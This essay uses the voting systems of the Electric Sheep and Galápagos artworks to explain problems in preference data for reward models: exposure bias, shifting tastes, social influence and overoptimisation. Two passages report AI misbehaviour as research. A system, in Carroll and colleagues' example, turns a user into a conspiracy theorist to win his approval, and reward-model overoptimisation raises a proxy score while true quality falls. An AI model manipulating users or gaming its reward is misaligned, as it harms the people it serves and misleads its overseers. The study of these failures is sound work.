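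Even the play counts would overstate how many people saw a sheep. In 2003 a typical computer stored about nine minutes of animation. Left running for eight hours overnight, it would have played its whole collection about 53 times, quite possibly with no one watching. The project advises new users to leave the screensaver running overnight so that it can download its first sheep.

Paying subscribers receive "Gold" sheep, and the project tells them to check that the software is set to play only Gold sheep when any are available. Subscribers with this setting wouldn't normally see the free sheep, so a difference in approval between the two kinds could come from the animations or from the people watching them. Gold and free sheep also have different screen shapes.

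### Silence and volunteers

When a sheep plays and nobody votes, the viewer may have disliked it, liked it mildly, looked away, or never learned which keys to press. There may also have been no viewer. If $a$ is the share of displays that somebody watches, $w$ the share of watchers willing to vote, and $q$ the share of those who like the sheep enough to press the up arrow, then

$$\text{up votes per display} = a \times w \times q$$

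With $a = 0.1$, $w = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$, a sheep gets ten up votes in 1,000 displays. Its approval rate is 1% of all displays, 10% of displays that anyone watched, and 50% of displays watched by people who vote. Someone who counted every display without a vote as a rejection would conclude that almost everybody disliked the sheep, even though half the voters liked it.

This wouldn't affect the ranking of sheep if $a$ and $w$ were the same for all of them, because every rate would shrink by the same factor. But they probably weren't the same. When sheep lived only a few hours, one born at a quiet time of day could have spent most of its life on screens nobody was watching. Software faults also prevented some viewers from voting. According to Electric Sheep, macOS Catalina stopped people from voting through the screensaver, though it still worked as an ordinary application. A lack of votes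 from those Macs doesn't show that their owners were indifferent.

Logging whether anyone was at the keyboard would solve only part of the problem, because people who vote may differ from those who don't. Suppose 80 of 100 viewers prefer calm sheep and 20 prefer flashy ones. If 5% of the first group and half of the second vote, flashy sheep win by ten votes to four, even though most viewers prefer calm ones.

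Most users never voted, which is another possible explanation for the Las Vegas Effect. The flashy winners may have reflected the taste of people excited enough to press a key. Nobody seems to have surveyed the viewers who didn't vote, so there is no evidence either way.

If researchers knew how likely each group was to vote, they could correct the counts by dividing each group's votes by its turnout. In the example, $4 / 0.05 = 80$ and $10 / 0.5 = 20$, which recovers the true split. But researchers can't work out each group's turnout from the votes alone. They would have to pick viewers at random, including people who normally never vote, and ask them directly. Some would refuse, but the researchers would at least know how many.

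### Breeding from past winners

Breeding gradually fills the flock with relatives of past winners, so most new votes are about one kind of sheep. Suppose a flock of thirty has 24 bright, fast sheep descended from one favourite and six from other families. If a researcher picks pairs at random, about 63% will contain two members of the large family and about 3% will contain two of the other six. A reward model trained on these pairs may rank bright, fast sheep accurately, but its scores for dark, slow ones will be close to guesses.

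Deleting sheep after a few unlucky displays makes the problem worse. Suppose 10% of displays of a good sheep lead to an up vote, and the server deletes any sheep that has no votes after ten displays. The chance of deletion is $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$, so about a third of such sheep disappear with a recorded approval rate of zero. A mediocre sheep that gets two early votes survives, and later displays will probably bring its rate back down, but a deleted sheep is never shown again, so its rate stays at zero.

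The missing examples matter more for training than for the artwork. A viewer can judge an unfamiliar dark sheep on sight, but a reward model has to extrapolate its score from the sheep it was trained on.

Breeding from winners does help the training data in one way, by directing people's attention to the better candidates. Most random genetic codes probably make dull animations, and votes on these would mainly teach a model to recognise dullness. A generator that already makes good pictures needs finer judgements. Training on early judgements alone sometimes led to the endless rallies in Pong. A good record therefore needs many votes on current winners and some on everything else.

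In Electric Sheep, random and hand-designed sheep could bring back styles that breeding had lost, if they collected votes quickly enough to stay.

### Random exposure and logged probabilities

One remedy is to reserve some displays, perhaps one in ten, for candidates chosen at random from the whole archive, including dead ones. Electric Sheep could do this because its server keeps old genetic codes, though it would have to redraw any sheep whose animation no longer exists. Draves told Devenot in 2012 that each frame took about an hour to draw, so a five-second sheep at thirty frames a second would need about 150 hours of computer time.

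Another option is to record the probability that the system would show each candidate at that moment. This can correct errors that a count of displays would miss. Suppose a bright sheep and a dark sheep are equally good, and that 10% of daytime displays lead to an up vote but only 2% of night-time ones, because fewer people are watching. The server makes 1,000 displays by day and 1,000 by night, each showing one of the two sheep. It picks the bright sheep for 90% of the daytime displays and the dark sheep for 90% of the night-time ones.

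| | Bright sheep | Dark sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime displays | 900 | 100 |
| Daytime votes | 90 | 10 |
| Night-time displays | 100 | 900 |
| Night-time votes | 2 | 18 |
| Simple approval rate | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| Corrected rate | 6% | 6% |

Both sheep had 1,000 displays, yet the bright one appears to be more than three times as popular. The correction, called inverse propensity weighting, divides each vote by the probability of the display that produced it. For the bright sheep this gives

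$$\frac{90/0.9 + 2/0.1}{2000} = \frac{100 + 20}{2000} = 6\%$$

and the dark sheep gets the same result. A vote for a sheep that the server rarely shows counts for more, because it stands in for votes the sheep would have received with more displays.

The method fails when a probability is zero, so it can't account for a sheep that the server has deleted. Very small probabilities are awkward too, since one vote at a probability of 1% counts as a hundred. The method also corrects only for what the system showed, not for viewers who chose not to vote, so a random survey would still be useful.

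### Turning votes into training

A footstep in Galápagos converts easily into comparisons. A visitor who picks one creature from twelve has preferred it to eleven others, so the choice yields eleven pairs for training a reward model. Treating them as eleven separate votes would exaggerate the evidence, though. They come from one choice, which carries at most 3.6 bits, and eleven independent comparisons could carry 11 bits. A better approach extends the Bradley–Terry model to the whole set:

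$$P(i \text{ is chosen}) = \frac{\exp(r_i)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2) + \dots + \exp(r_{12})}$$

If all the scores are equal, each creature has a one-in-twelve chance, or about 8%. A creature that leads eleven equal rivals by 1 has about a 20% chance. When two creatures survive a round, the record shows that people preferred both to the other ten, but not which of the two they liked more.

Electric Sheep's votes are harder to convert into comparisons because people judged one sheep at a time. If the same viewer votes for one sheep and against another on the same evening, the viewer probably prefers the first. Pairing votes from different viewers is riskier. Suppose Ana votes for three sheep because she likes nearly everything, and Ben votes against three others because he is hard to please. Pairing each of her votes with each of his produces nine comparisons that neither of them made, and these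 may mainly reflect their different standards.

A model can learn from single votes without pairing them. One simple method gives every sheep a score $r_i$ and every viewer a threshold $t_v$, and predicts that when viewer $v$ votes on sheep $i$,

$$P(\text{up vote}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(t_v - r_i)}$$

For a sheep with a score of 1, a generous viewer with a threshold of −1 votes up 88% of the time, while a harsh viewer with a threshold of 2 votes up 27% of the time. Fitting the thresholds prevents generous viewers from making the sheep they vote on look better than they are. But fitting them requires several votes from each viewer, and so again a record of who voted.

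For language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which trains on answers that each carry a single good or bad label, so nobody has to compare two answers to the same question. This suits the thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback that many people give. It doesn't solve the problems with exposure or missing votes, though. A missing vote still doesn't mean that somebody disliked the answer.

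Votes can also select candidates directly, without a reward model, as they did in both artworks. *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2024) applies this to a modern image generator. Each genotype is a point in the generator's latent space, a list of numbers that the generator turns into a picture, and several people's combined ratings determine its fitness. This kind of search can find better pictures without changing the generator's weights, but people have to judge every new round because no model has learned to predict their ratings.

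*Learning the Designer's Preferences to Drive Evolution* (2020) combines evolution with a learned model of preferences. EDD, a program for designing game rooms, evolves suggested layouts while the model learns the designer's style from a growing record of their actions and choices. The program scores each layout with a fixed fitness formula, then adds the model's prediction of what the designer would like. The prediction gets more weight as the model becomes more confident.

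The model in EDD is close to a reward model inside an evolutionary system, though this comparison is an inference. Electric Sheep could have worked similarly, relying on real votes at first and giving predictions more influence as they became accurate. Predictions might also have given a new sheep a provisional score before anyone saw it. But EDD's model learns from one designer at work, so it doesn't have to combine the tastes of thousands of strangers or guess who was watching.

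### The nearest existing cases

The 2026 festival text for highlike's *The Electric Sheep* describes an AI that "learns to please its human audience". It doesn't mention a model trained on votes, and the description would also fit breeding the popular sheep. *Learnable Fractal Flames* (2024) trains fractal flames to match reference pictures. In principle, a reward model's score could replace the measure of similarity to a picture, and the computer could then adjust a sheep's code to raise its predicted popularity instead of waiting for a helpful mutation. Nobody appears to have tried this with real votes.

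The fractal-dimension curve that Draves and colleagues published in 2008 is probably the closest thing to a reward model for Electric Sheep, because it could roughly score a sheep that nobody had seen. But a generator trained only on that score could get the highest score by producing dull patterns with the right dimension.

Anyone building a larger dataset would also have to consider copyright. According to Electric Sheep's *remix and reuse* page, sheep bred by the algorithm are free for non-commercial use with credit, while the licence for hand-designed sheep requires only credit. Commercial use of the bred sheep may require a paid licence. A company that used only hand-designed sheep to avoid this cost would leave out the results of breeding and train its model on different images from those most viewers saw. The page covers images and animations but doesn't mention votes.

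Pick-a-Pic, a dataset by Kirstain and colleagues (2023), is much closer to what training requires. Users of a public web app chose between generated images, so each vote came with a known alternative. Showing the images on the same screen also removes much of the exposure problem, because the rejected image had the same chance to be seen. But the users were still volunteers, and people who enjoy making pictures with AI may have different tastes from people who only look at them.

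Votes from Chatbot Arena can also serve as training data. Because the models are anonymous, a famous name shouldn't sway the vote. But the site shows some models more often than others, so a developer training on these votes would see many comparisons between strong models and fewer involving weak ones, much as breeding in Electric Sheep fills the flock with relatives of past winners. Visitors also choose the questions, and if they mostly ask about programming, their votes will be a poor guide to what a nurse or a schoolteacher needs.

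### Taste and truth

Much of the artworks' method could carry over to training a model on judgements of taste, especially Galápagos's side-by-side choices and its new votes on every generation.

If a researcher trains a reward model on some sheep and tests it on their siblings, the model may do well just by recognising the family. The researcher could use Electric Sheep's family trees to set aside entire families for the test, which would show whether the model had learned anything more general about what people like.

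Votes are better evidence of what people enjoy than of what is true, because people can hardly be mistaken about enjoying a sheep but can easily like a medical answer that's false. Suppose 100 people compare two answers about a safe dose, one wrong but confident and the other correct but cautious. If 20 people know the right dose and choose the correct answer, and 70% of the other 80 choose the confident one, the wrong answer wins by 56 votes to 44.

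Collecting more votes makes this worse. If each voter independently has a 44% chance of picking the correct answer, a majority of 101 voters will be right only about 11% of the time. Random exposure and a perfect log wouldn't help, because the log would accurately show that most people preferred the wrong answer.

Harm is harder still for votes to detect. People usually vote on an answer before they have acted on it, so the vote can't reflect what happened afterwards. The person harmed may also be somebody else. A swindler who asks for a convincing letter may be delighted with the result, and the people who receive the letter don't get a vote. Averages can hide rare disasters too, since advice that pleases 99 people and seriously injures one has an approval rate of 99%. (Art isn't entirely exempt. A flashing animation could be popular with most viewers and dangerous for someone with photosensitive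 epilepsy.)

Votes are more useful after someone has checked the answers. If a pharmacist confirms that three explanations of a dose are correct and safe, patients can vote on which one they find easiest to follow.

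## What happens when voters' tastes change?

A vote records what one person liked on one day. By the time a server acts on it, or a company trains a model on it, that person may like something else, or different people may be voting. These two changes can produce the same vote totals but need different remedies. If people's tastes have changed, the same people need to vote again, but if new people are voting, somebody has to decide how much their votes should count relative to those of the regulars.

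The system can also change voters' tastes. Viewers might come to enjoy bright, fast sheep after months of watching them, or think better of a sheep after seeing its high vote count. New votes would then partly measure the system's effect on its voters.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose 100 regular viewers vote in January, and 60% of them prefer calm sheep to flashy ones. By December 300 newcomers have joined, and only 30% of the 400 voters prefer calm sheep. Several histories fit these totals:

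| What happened | Regulars who prefer calm sheep | Newcomers who prefer calm sheep | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the electorate changed | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| The regulars changed and newcomers agree with them | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A mixture | 45% | 25% | 30% |

If each vote carries a code number for the voter, a researcher can separate changes in regular voters' tastes from the effect of newcomers by looking at the regulars' votes alone. For example, if support for calm sheep falls by 30 points overall but by 15 points among regulars, the regulars' change of taste explains half of the fall and the newcomers explain the rest.

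This comparison can mislead when regulars leave. If 60 of 100 regulars prefer calm sheep, and 30 of those 60 get fed up and uninstall the screensaver, the share who prefer calm sheep falls from 60% to 43% (30 of the remaining 70), even though nobody's taste has changed. The researcher should compare the 70 with their own votes in January, which also split 43 to 57.

Even a perfect record of the regulars' votes doesn't show why their tastes changed. Fashions may have shifted elsewhere, or the flock may have shaped their taste. Finding out takes an experiment. The project could show randomly chosen viewers a flock that no votes had influenced, then ask all viewers about the same test sheep a year later. If only the viewers of the flock shaped by votes had come to prefer flashy sheep, the voting system would be the likely cause.

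People also contradict themselves without changing their minds. If a viewer gives the wrong answer by accident 5% of the time, two answers to the same question will disagree about 9.5% of the time ($2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95$). Now suppose 20% of answers differ after a year. If a share $d$ of viewers has really switched sides, then

$$0.095\,(1 - d) + 0.905\,d = 0.20$$

which gives $d \approx 13\%$. A researcher who ignored the accidents would overestimate taste drift by half. Asking a few questions twice in the same sitting gives an estimate of how common the accidents are.

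### Changed minds or careless answers?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used repeats like these when asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people in the analysis each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with 60 comparisons per session. Six comparisons came up twice in every session.

People changed their answers to the repeated comparisons around 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the relationship was weak (correlation of −0.12).

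These changes made people harder to predict. Trained models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. In three of four tests, a model trained on one session also got significantly worse over later sessions for the least stable group.

Many participants took fewer facts about the patients into account as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Likewise, if a viewer of Electric Sheep started voting for every bright sheep, the votes wouldn't show whether the viewer had discovered a love of colour or stopped paying attention.

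Standards can also rise while tastes stay much the same. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people who train a computer agent by rating its behaviour first reward it for trying, then expect it to succeed. The researchers found that people rated similar behaviour inconsistently in longer tasks. Rising standards could explain this, although careless rating could produce the same pattern.

Rising standards would be a problem for Electric Sheep's votes too. A sheep that impressed viewers in 2001 might have received a down vote after the graphics improved in 2003, even from someone who still liked the same shapes and colours. Side-by-side comparisons of old and new candidates, as in DarwinTunes, mostly avoid this problem.

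### Electric Sheep's changing electorate

Draves counted 650 internet addresses that contributed frames during ten days in October 2001. By 2012, Devenot reported over 450,000 participants. If each address belonged to one person and all of them stayed, those 650 people would have made up about 0.14% of the 2012 total.

The two figures measure different things, since the first leaves out users who contributed no frames and the second may include people who had stopped using the software. But even under very generous assumptions, the electorate could hardly have stayed the same. If each address in 2001 represented ten people, none of them ever left, and only a tenth of the 2012 participants were active, the original users would still make up only about 14% of active users (6,500 out of 45,000).

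About 150 computers were drawing frames at any one time in October 2001, but only 135 in November 2003, although the number of contributors had more than doubled. Neither count is a reliable measure of the number of voters.

The kinds of people probably changed as well. The early Linux users were probably mostly programmers and enthusiasts, whereas by 2012 people could watch sheep on an iPad or an Android device. (The man who brought Electric Sheep to Windows had never seen a sheep, according to notes on a 2004 talk published by Interconnected (2004). He converted the whole program so that he could.)

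This doesn't prove that the newcomers liked different sheep, since programmers and iPad owners might have similar tastes. But if their tastes did differ, the Las Vegas Effect could have grown along with the audience without any viewer coming to prefer brighter colours.

### How quickly should old votes fade?

A simple way to follow changing votes is to give old ones less weight. Suppose animation A gets 10 votes a day for 100 days, then every voter switches to animation B. If the server weights all votes equally, A has 1,000 by then, and B needs another 100 days to catch up.

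Now suppose each vote loses half its weight every seven days. A vote that is $t$ days old counts as $2^{-t/7}$ of a new one, so A's score settles at

$$\frac{10}{1 - 2^{-1/7}} \approx 106$$

After the switch, A's score halves in a week while B's climbs to the same level, about 53 points, so the server detects the change 93 days sooner.

Giving older votes less weight makes the result noisier. A's 1,000 votes now have a total weight of only about 106, and a few unusual voters can move the result further. The older votes still contribute something, so the loss of precision is a little less severe than a drop from 1,000 votes to 106 would be. A standard formula for weighted votes, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives a precision equal to that of about 202 equally weighted votes.

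The table shows how the half-life affects speed and noise. The last column gives the usual 95% margin of error, assuming that opinion is evenly split and votes are independent.

| Half-life | Days until B catches A | Total weight after 100 days | Equivalent number of equal votes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 20 | 30 | ±18 points |
| 7 days | 7 | 106 | 202 | ±7 points |
| 30 days | 28 | 394 | 709 | ±4 points |
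| None | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3 points |

A short half-life suits a popular site whose users change their minds often. If a site gets only ten votes a day, a half-life of one day is far too short, because the score would swing even if nobody's taste had changed. Any short half-life also handles seasonal tastes poorly. If people like snowy pictures every winter, one winter's votes will count for almost nothing by the following December on a server with a seven-day half-life.

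Fading also treats the two kinds of change alike. Suppose the regulars voted once, in January, and haven't changed their minds. By December their votes carry almost no weight, and the newcomers decide the result. Keeping each person's latest vote at full weight would avoid this, but the server would need to record who cast each vote, and some of those people may no longer use the product.

### Live votes and frozen reward models

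Galápagos could respond to a change of taste within a single round, because whoever was in the room chose the survivors. A typical sheep in Electric Sheep lived only a few hours in 2003, so the flock could probably have changed within days. But if years of voting for bright sheep had removed every dark one, viewers who tired of brightness would have had to wait for a designer to make a dark sheep or for a random code to produce one by chance.

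A reward model doesn't change unless the company retrains it. If the company trains it on votes collected until day 100, the model ranks A above B. It still does on day 200, although everybody has preferred B for 100 days. Retraining on the whole record on day 200 doesn't fix the problem, because the record then contains 1,000 votes for each.

The usual penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point does not solve the problem of changing tastes. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that such a penalty limits how far the model can move in pursuit of a reward, but "does not repair a stale or exploitable reward".

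Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply fading votes to language models. They start from direct preference optimisation, the method that skips the separate reward model, and multiply each comparison's influence on training by

$$\gamma^{\,T - t - 1}$$

where $t$ is when someone made the comparison, $T$ is the present, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. In several of their experiments $\gamma$ was 0.95, which halves a comparison's weight about every 13.5 time steps. With equal amounts of data at each step, 100 steps of comparisons then weigh about as much as 20 fresh ones.

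The researchers tested the fading method on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, using data with simulated preference changes. In one dataset, one reward model labelled the early comparisons and another with different standards labelled the later ones. The fading method outperformed ordinary training by up to 20 percentage points. The gap was largest when the change was strong and came late, because ordinary training then learned mostly from out-of-date labels. When preferences didn't change, the two methods did equally well.

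Another test used survey answers that shifted gradually from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. The fading method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. Adding the date to each question made no meaningful difference.

The survey test resembles a change in who votes more than a change in voters' tastes, since it replaces one country's opinions with another's. The method works in both cases because it follows the most recent votes, but that may not always be desirable. If a company still has its American users when Brazilians join, a model that has learned to ignore the older votes serves only some of its users.

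Son and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error when preferences drift. For a simple class of models and a fixed amount of drift, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, compared with the square root for standard methods when preferences are stable. Halving the bound therefore takes about 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. Both bounds describe the worst case, so the actual effect of drift may be much smaller.

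Some newer systems are designed to keep learning while people use them. *PREFER* (2026) describes a program that summarises product reviews according to what each user cares about and updates its estimate of those interests after every interaction. In a simulation, a user's interest moved steadily from one aspect of a product to another. The program's estimate lagged behind because it received feedback only after showing each summary. A version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that didn't, probably because it kept showing things the user hadn't recently favoured.

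*PEARL* (2026) handles cases where only some users change, and a single half-life would discard good information about everyone else. In one test, simulated preferences shifted quickly over the first three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. By the tenth round, PEARL was 3.6 points ahead of a method that always acted on its best current guess. Exploring during the shift had given PEARL information that became useful once preferences settled.

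*PEARL* doesn't test endless drift, which it treats as unrealistic because people's preferences eventually stabilise. That may be true of individuals, but an electorate that keeps attracting new voters could drift for years even if each voter's tastes settle quickly.

Random choices help for much the same reason in both programs and in Electric Sheep. A server that shows only last year's favourites can't find out that viewers would now prefer something else. The random sheep probably looked like wasted effort whenever tastes were stable, but they would have been valuable after a change. (None of these studies discusses the artworks, so this comparison is an inference.)

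### Votes that produce more votes

In 2002 Draves suggested that attention might work like gravity, so that "attraction begets attraction". He was writing about the whole project, where more users meant more computing power and better graphics, which would attract more users. A single popular sheep could benefit in a similar way, because it lived longer and so had more chances to collect votes. People may also like a sheep more because they know others do.

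Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested that last effect on songs in an online experiment called Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They offered 14,341 people a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands, which participants could listen to, rate and download. A randomly chosen fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

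Downloads were spread less evenly across songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group, which saw no download counts. Different worlds also produced different hits, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Songs that did best in the independent group rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but almost any other result was possible.

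The researchers first ran a version that showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each participant, then one that listed them by popularity. Inequality and unpredictability were greater with the ranked list, which made the counts more noticeable and put the leading songs where people would see them first.

However, the participants changed between the versions. According to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, 36% were female in the first version and 74% in the second, largely because they were recruited from different parts of the same website. The researchers doubt that this had much effect, but the comparison between the grid and the ranked list is still weaker than the comparisons within each version, where participants were randomly assigned to see the download counts or not.

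A later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, swapped the songs' popularity figures so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the swapped ranking did not become real for the market as a whole.

An Electric Sheep flock resembles a single Music Lab world. Its winners might have lost if the same people had started again with the same sheep, so we can't tell from one flock's history how much of a sheep's success came from its looks. To find out, Draves would have needed to run several copies of the same flock at once and randomly assign viewers to them.

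### The effect of one false vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured social influence by randomly altering the ratings of comments on a news site over five months. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Random assignment matters because a highly rated comment may simply be good, and later readers would then like it anyway.

*Social influence bias* (2013) found that a false up vote on a comment made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote it up, and raised its final rating by 25% on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 50 viewers in 1,000 would normally have voted up, about 66 would after the false vote. False down votes attracted some further down votes, but other readers corrected them with extra up votes, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

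The influence also depended on the subject. Comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed the snowball effect, while those on economics, technology, "fun" and general news did not. Votes on animations may not follow either pattern.

A false vote could change people's opinions or bring out different voters, the same ambiguity as with the calm and flashy sheep. The researchers had followed the same users over time, which helped them separate the two explanations. Sean Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the altered ratings led more people to vote but didn't seem to attract a different type of voter. The share of up votes did change within groups of users, so changed opinions explain at least part of the effect.

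A larger experiment on Reddit, a site where users post links and comments, found a different pattern. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports the results of random votes on 93,019 posts and 128,316 comments. An up vote raised posts' final ratings by 11% on average but didn't raise comments' ratings. A down vote lowered posts' ratings by 5% and comments' ratings by 37%, so readers didn't reliably correct the down votes.

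Reddit uses votes to decide what people see first, whereas the other site ordered comments by time. A down vote on Reddit can therefore hurt a comment by hiding it, even if it changes nobody's opinion. This makes the Reddit result less useful for measuring whether people copy one another, but a better guide to a system like Electric Sheep, where votes also affected what people saw.

### Could Electric Sheep's voters see one another's votes?

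By 2012, users could look up any sheep's popularity on the server. Draves told Devenot that designers watched how their own sheep were doing, and called it "a total popularity contest".

Viewers who voted from the screensaver probably didn't see vote counts, since Draves describes the screen as showing one sheep after another and mentions no tally. These viewers were closer to Music Lab's independent group, except that earlier votes had influenced which sheep they saw. Draves doesn't say whether people who voted on the website in 2003 could see the totals.

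Designers may have passed the influence of the website's popularity figures on to viewers who never saw them. A designer who saw bright sheep winning could upload more of them, and those viewers' screens would then fill with bright sheep. The viewers would still vote independently, but on a selection shaped by the figures.

Voting was much more public in Galápagos, where everybody in the room could see who stood on which sensor and which creatures survived. A visitor might easily have copied a friend, or avoided a creature because a stranger had already chosen it. A researcher who wanted independent judgements would have had to let people in one at a time.

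### Whose preferences should the system serve?

If a system can change what people want, its designers have to choose between people's preferences before and after the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this choice using a person with several possible states of mind, each with its own scores for the system's actions.

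In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want this and scores it at −100. But seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every further exposure at +100. Three exposures in a row give very different totals depending on which Bob does the scoring:

- Bob at each moment: $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$
- Bob as he was at the start: $3 \times (-100) = -300$
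- Bob as he is at the end: $3 \times 100 = 300$

A system that maximises Bob's approval from moment to moment will convert him, because the many good scores he gives afterwards outweigh one bad one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same incentive. Judging everything by Bob's final opinion is worse, because it ignores his original objection. Carroll and colleagues compare this last method to standard RLHF, where people judge an answer after reading it.

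Using Bob's original preferences seems safer, and it works well in this case. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the company collected his preferences, the system will keep him one. If he starts to have doubts, it will push him back toward his old beliefs. Collecting new preferences may not help, because Bob will probably ask for more of the same.

Satisfying someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

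The paper compares eight answers:

| Whose judgement counts | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores what they objected to earlier |
| The person at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further, and can still influence them |
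| The person at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter their preferences | May leave the system unable to do much |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Makes the system less capable, and still allows tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person that the designers consider right | Somebody has to pick the version |
| Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often permits nothing except inaction |

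Carroll and colleagues find that every rule they compare either allows influence that people may have good reason to reject or is so cautious that the system becomes useless in some situations. They also don't think all influence is bad, since a tutor or therapy chatbot that changed nobody would be pointless.

The last rule is the most attractive where the stakes are high, because it doesn't require deciding which version of a person is the real one. It seems excessive for a screensaver. If viewers slowly learn to enjoy flashy sheep, serving their present taste does little harm, and they can switch the screensaver off.

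Carroll and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to the changing preferences of a whole group. A system can shift a group's preferences without changing anyone's mind, by causing some members to leave. When 30 of the 60 fans of calm sheep uninstalled the screensaver, support for flashy sheep among the remaining regulars rose from 40% to 57%. A system trained only for the approval of its current users would be rewarded for driving away users who disapprove. Designers could remove much of that incentive by still counting the people who left, which would put support for flashy sheep back at 40%.

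## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard on votes?

A model trained on votes can get worse even if the same people keep voting, vote sincerely and never change their tastes. Votes track quality imperfectly, so candidates win partly because they are better and partly because they have traits that attract votes without improving quality. Mild selection usually raises both quality and the score. If developers keep pushing the score up, a growing share of each gain comes from those other traits, and eventually quality can fall while the score still rises.

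Votes can be a poor measure of quality because people vote for things they wouldn't choose on reflection, such as a bright sheep that becomes tiring after an hour (voter bias). A reward model can also predict people's votes wrongly (reward-model error). Better predictions reduce reward-model error but not voter bias.

### Quality plus flashiness

Suppose a sheep's score is its quality plus its flashiness. Quality is how much viewers would enjoy watching the sheep for an evening, and flashiness is how strongly it catches their eye in the first few seconds. Each is rated 1, 2 or 3, and a flock of nine has one sheep for every combination.

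| Sheep selected | Average quality | Average flashiness | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Top three | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| Top one | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Selecting the top scorers raises the sheep's average quality, but half of the gain in score comes from flashiness. That share depends on how much each trait varies. If flashiness were 0, 3 or 6 instead, the top three scorers would be the three flashiest sheep, and their average quality would be 2, the same as the whole flock's.

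Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula for this effect. If quality $Q$ and flashiness $F$ vary independently and both follow a normal curve, the expected share of a gain in score that is real quality is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(F)}$$

Under this formula, quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Quality can fall only if its relationship to the score changes at the extremes. Suppose a little brightness improves a sheep but too much makes it tiring, while flashiness keeps increasing with brightness. Let quality be $6b - b^2$ and flashiness be $4b$, where $b$ is brightness.

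| Brightness | Quality | Flashiness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 6 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

Up to a brightness of 3, selecting for score also selects for quality. As brightness increases from 3 to 5, the score rises by 4 points while quality falls by 4. Someone watching only the score would have no reason to stop at 3.

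### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in language models. Collecting enough human votes would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and treated its scores as the truth. They used the judge to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models while tracking the judge's score.

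They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. To measure how far the result had moved from the starting model, they used KL divergence, which compares how likely each model is to give each answer. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

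With both methods, the judge's score rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the judge's score under best-of-$n$ closely followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how quickly it fades. The peak is at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, where the score is $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the best achievable score. The researchers chose this formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

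Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and a higher peak. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller model's.

The researchers think the fall came mainly from answers unlike those the reward model had trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. The experiment couldn't measure voter bias, as opposed to this kind of reward-model error, because the judge was correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people actually want as a separate source of over-optimisation.

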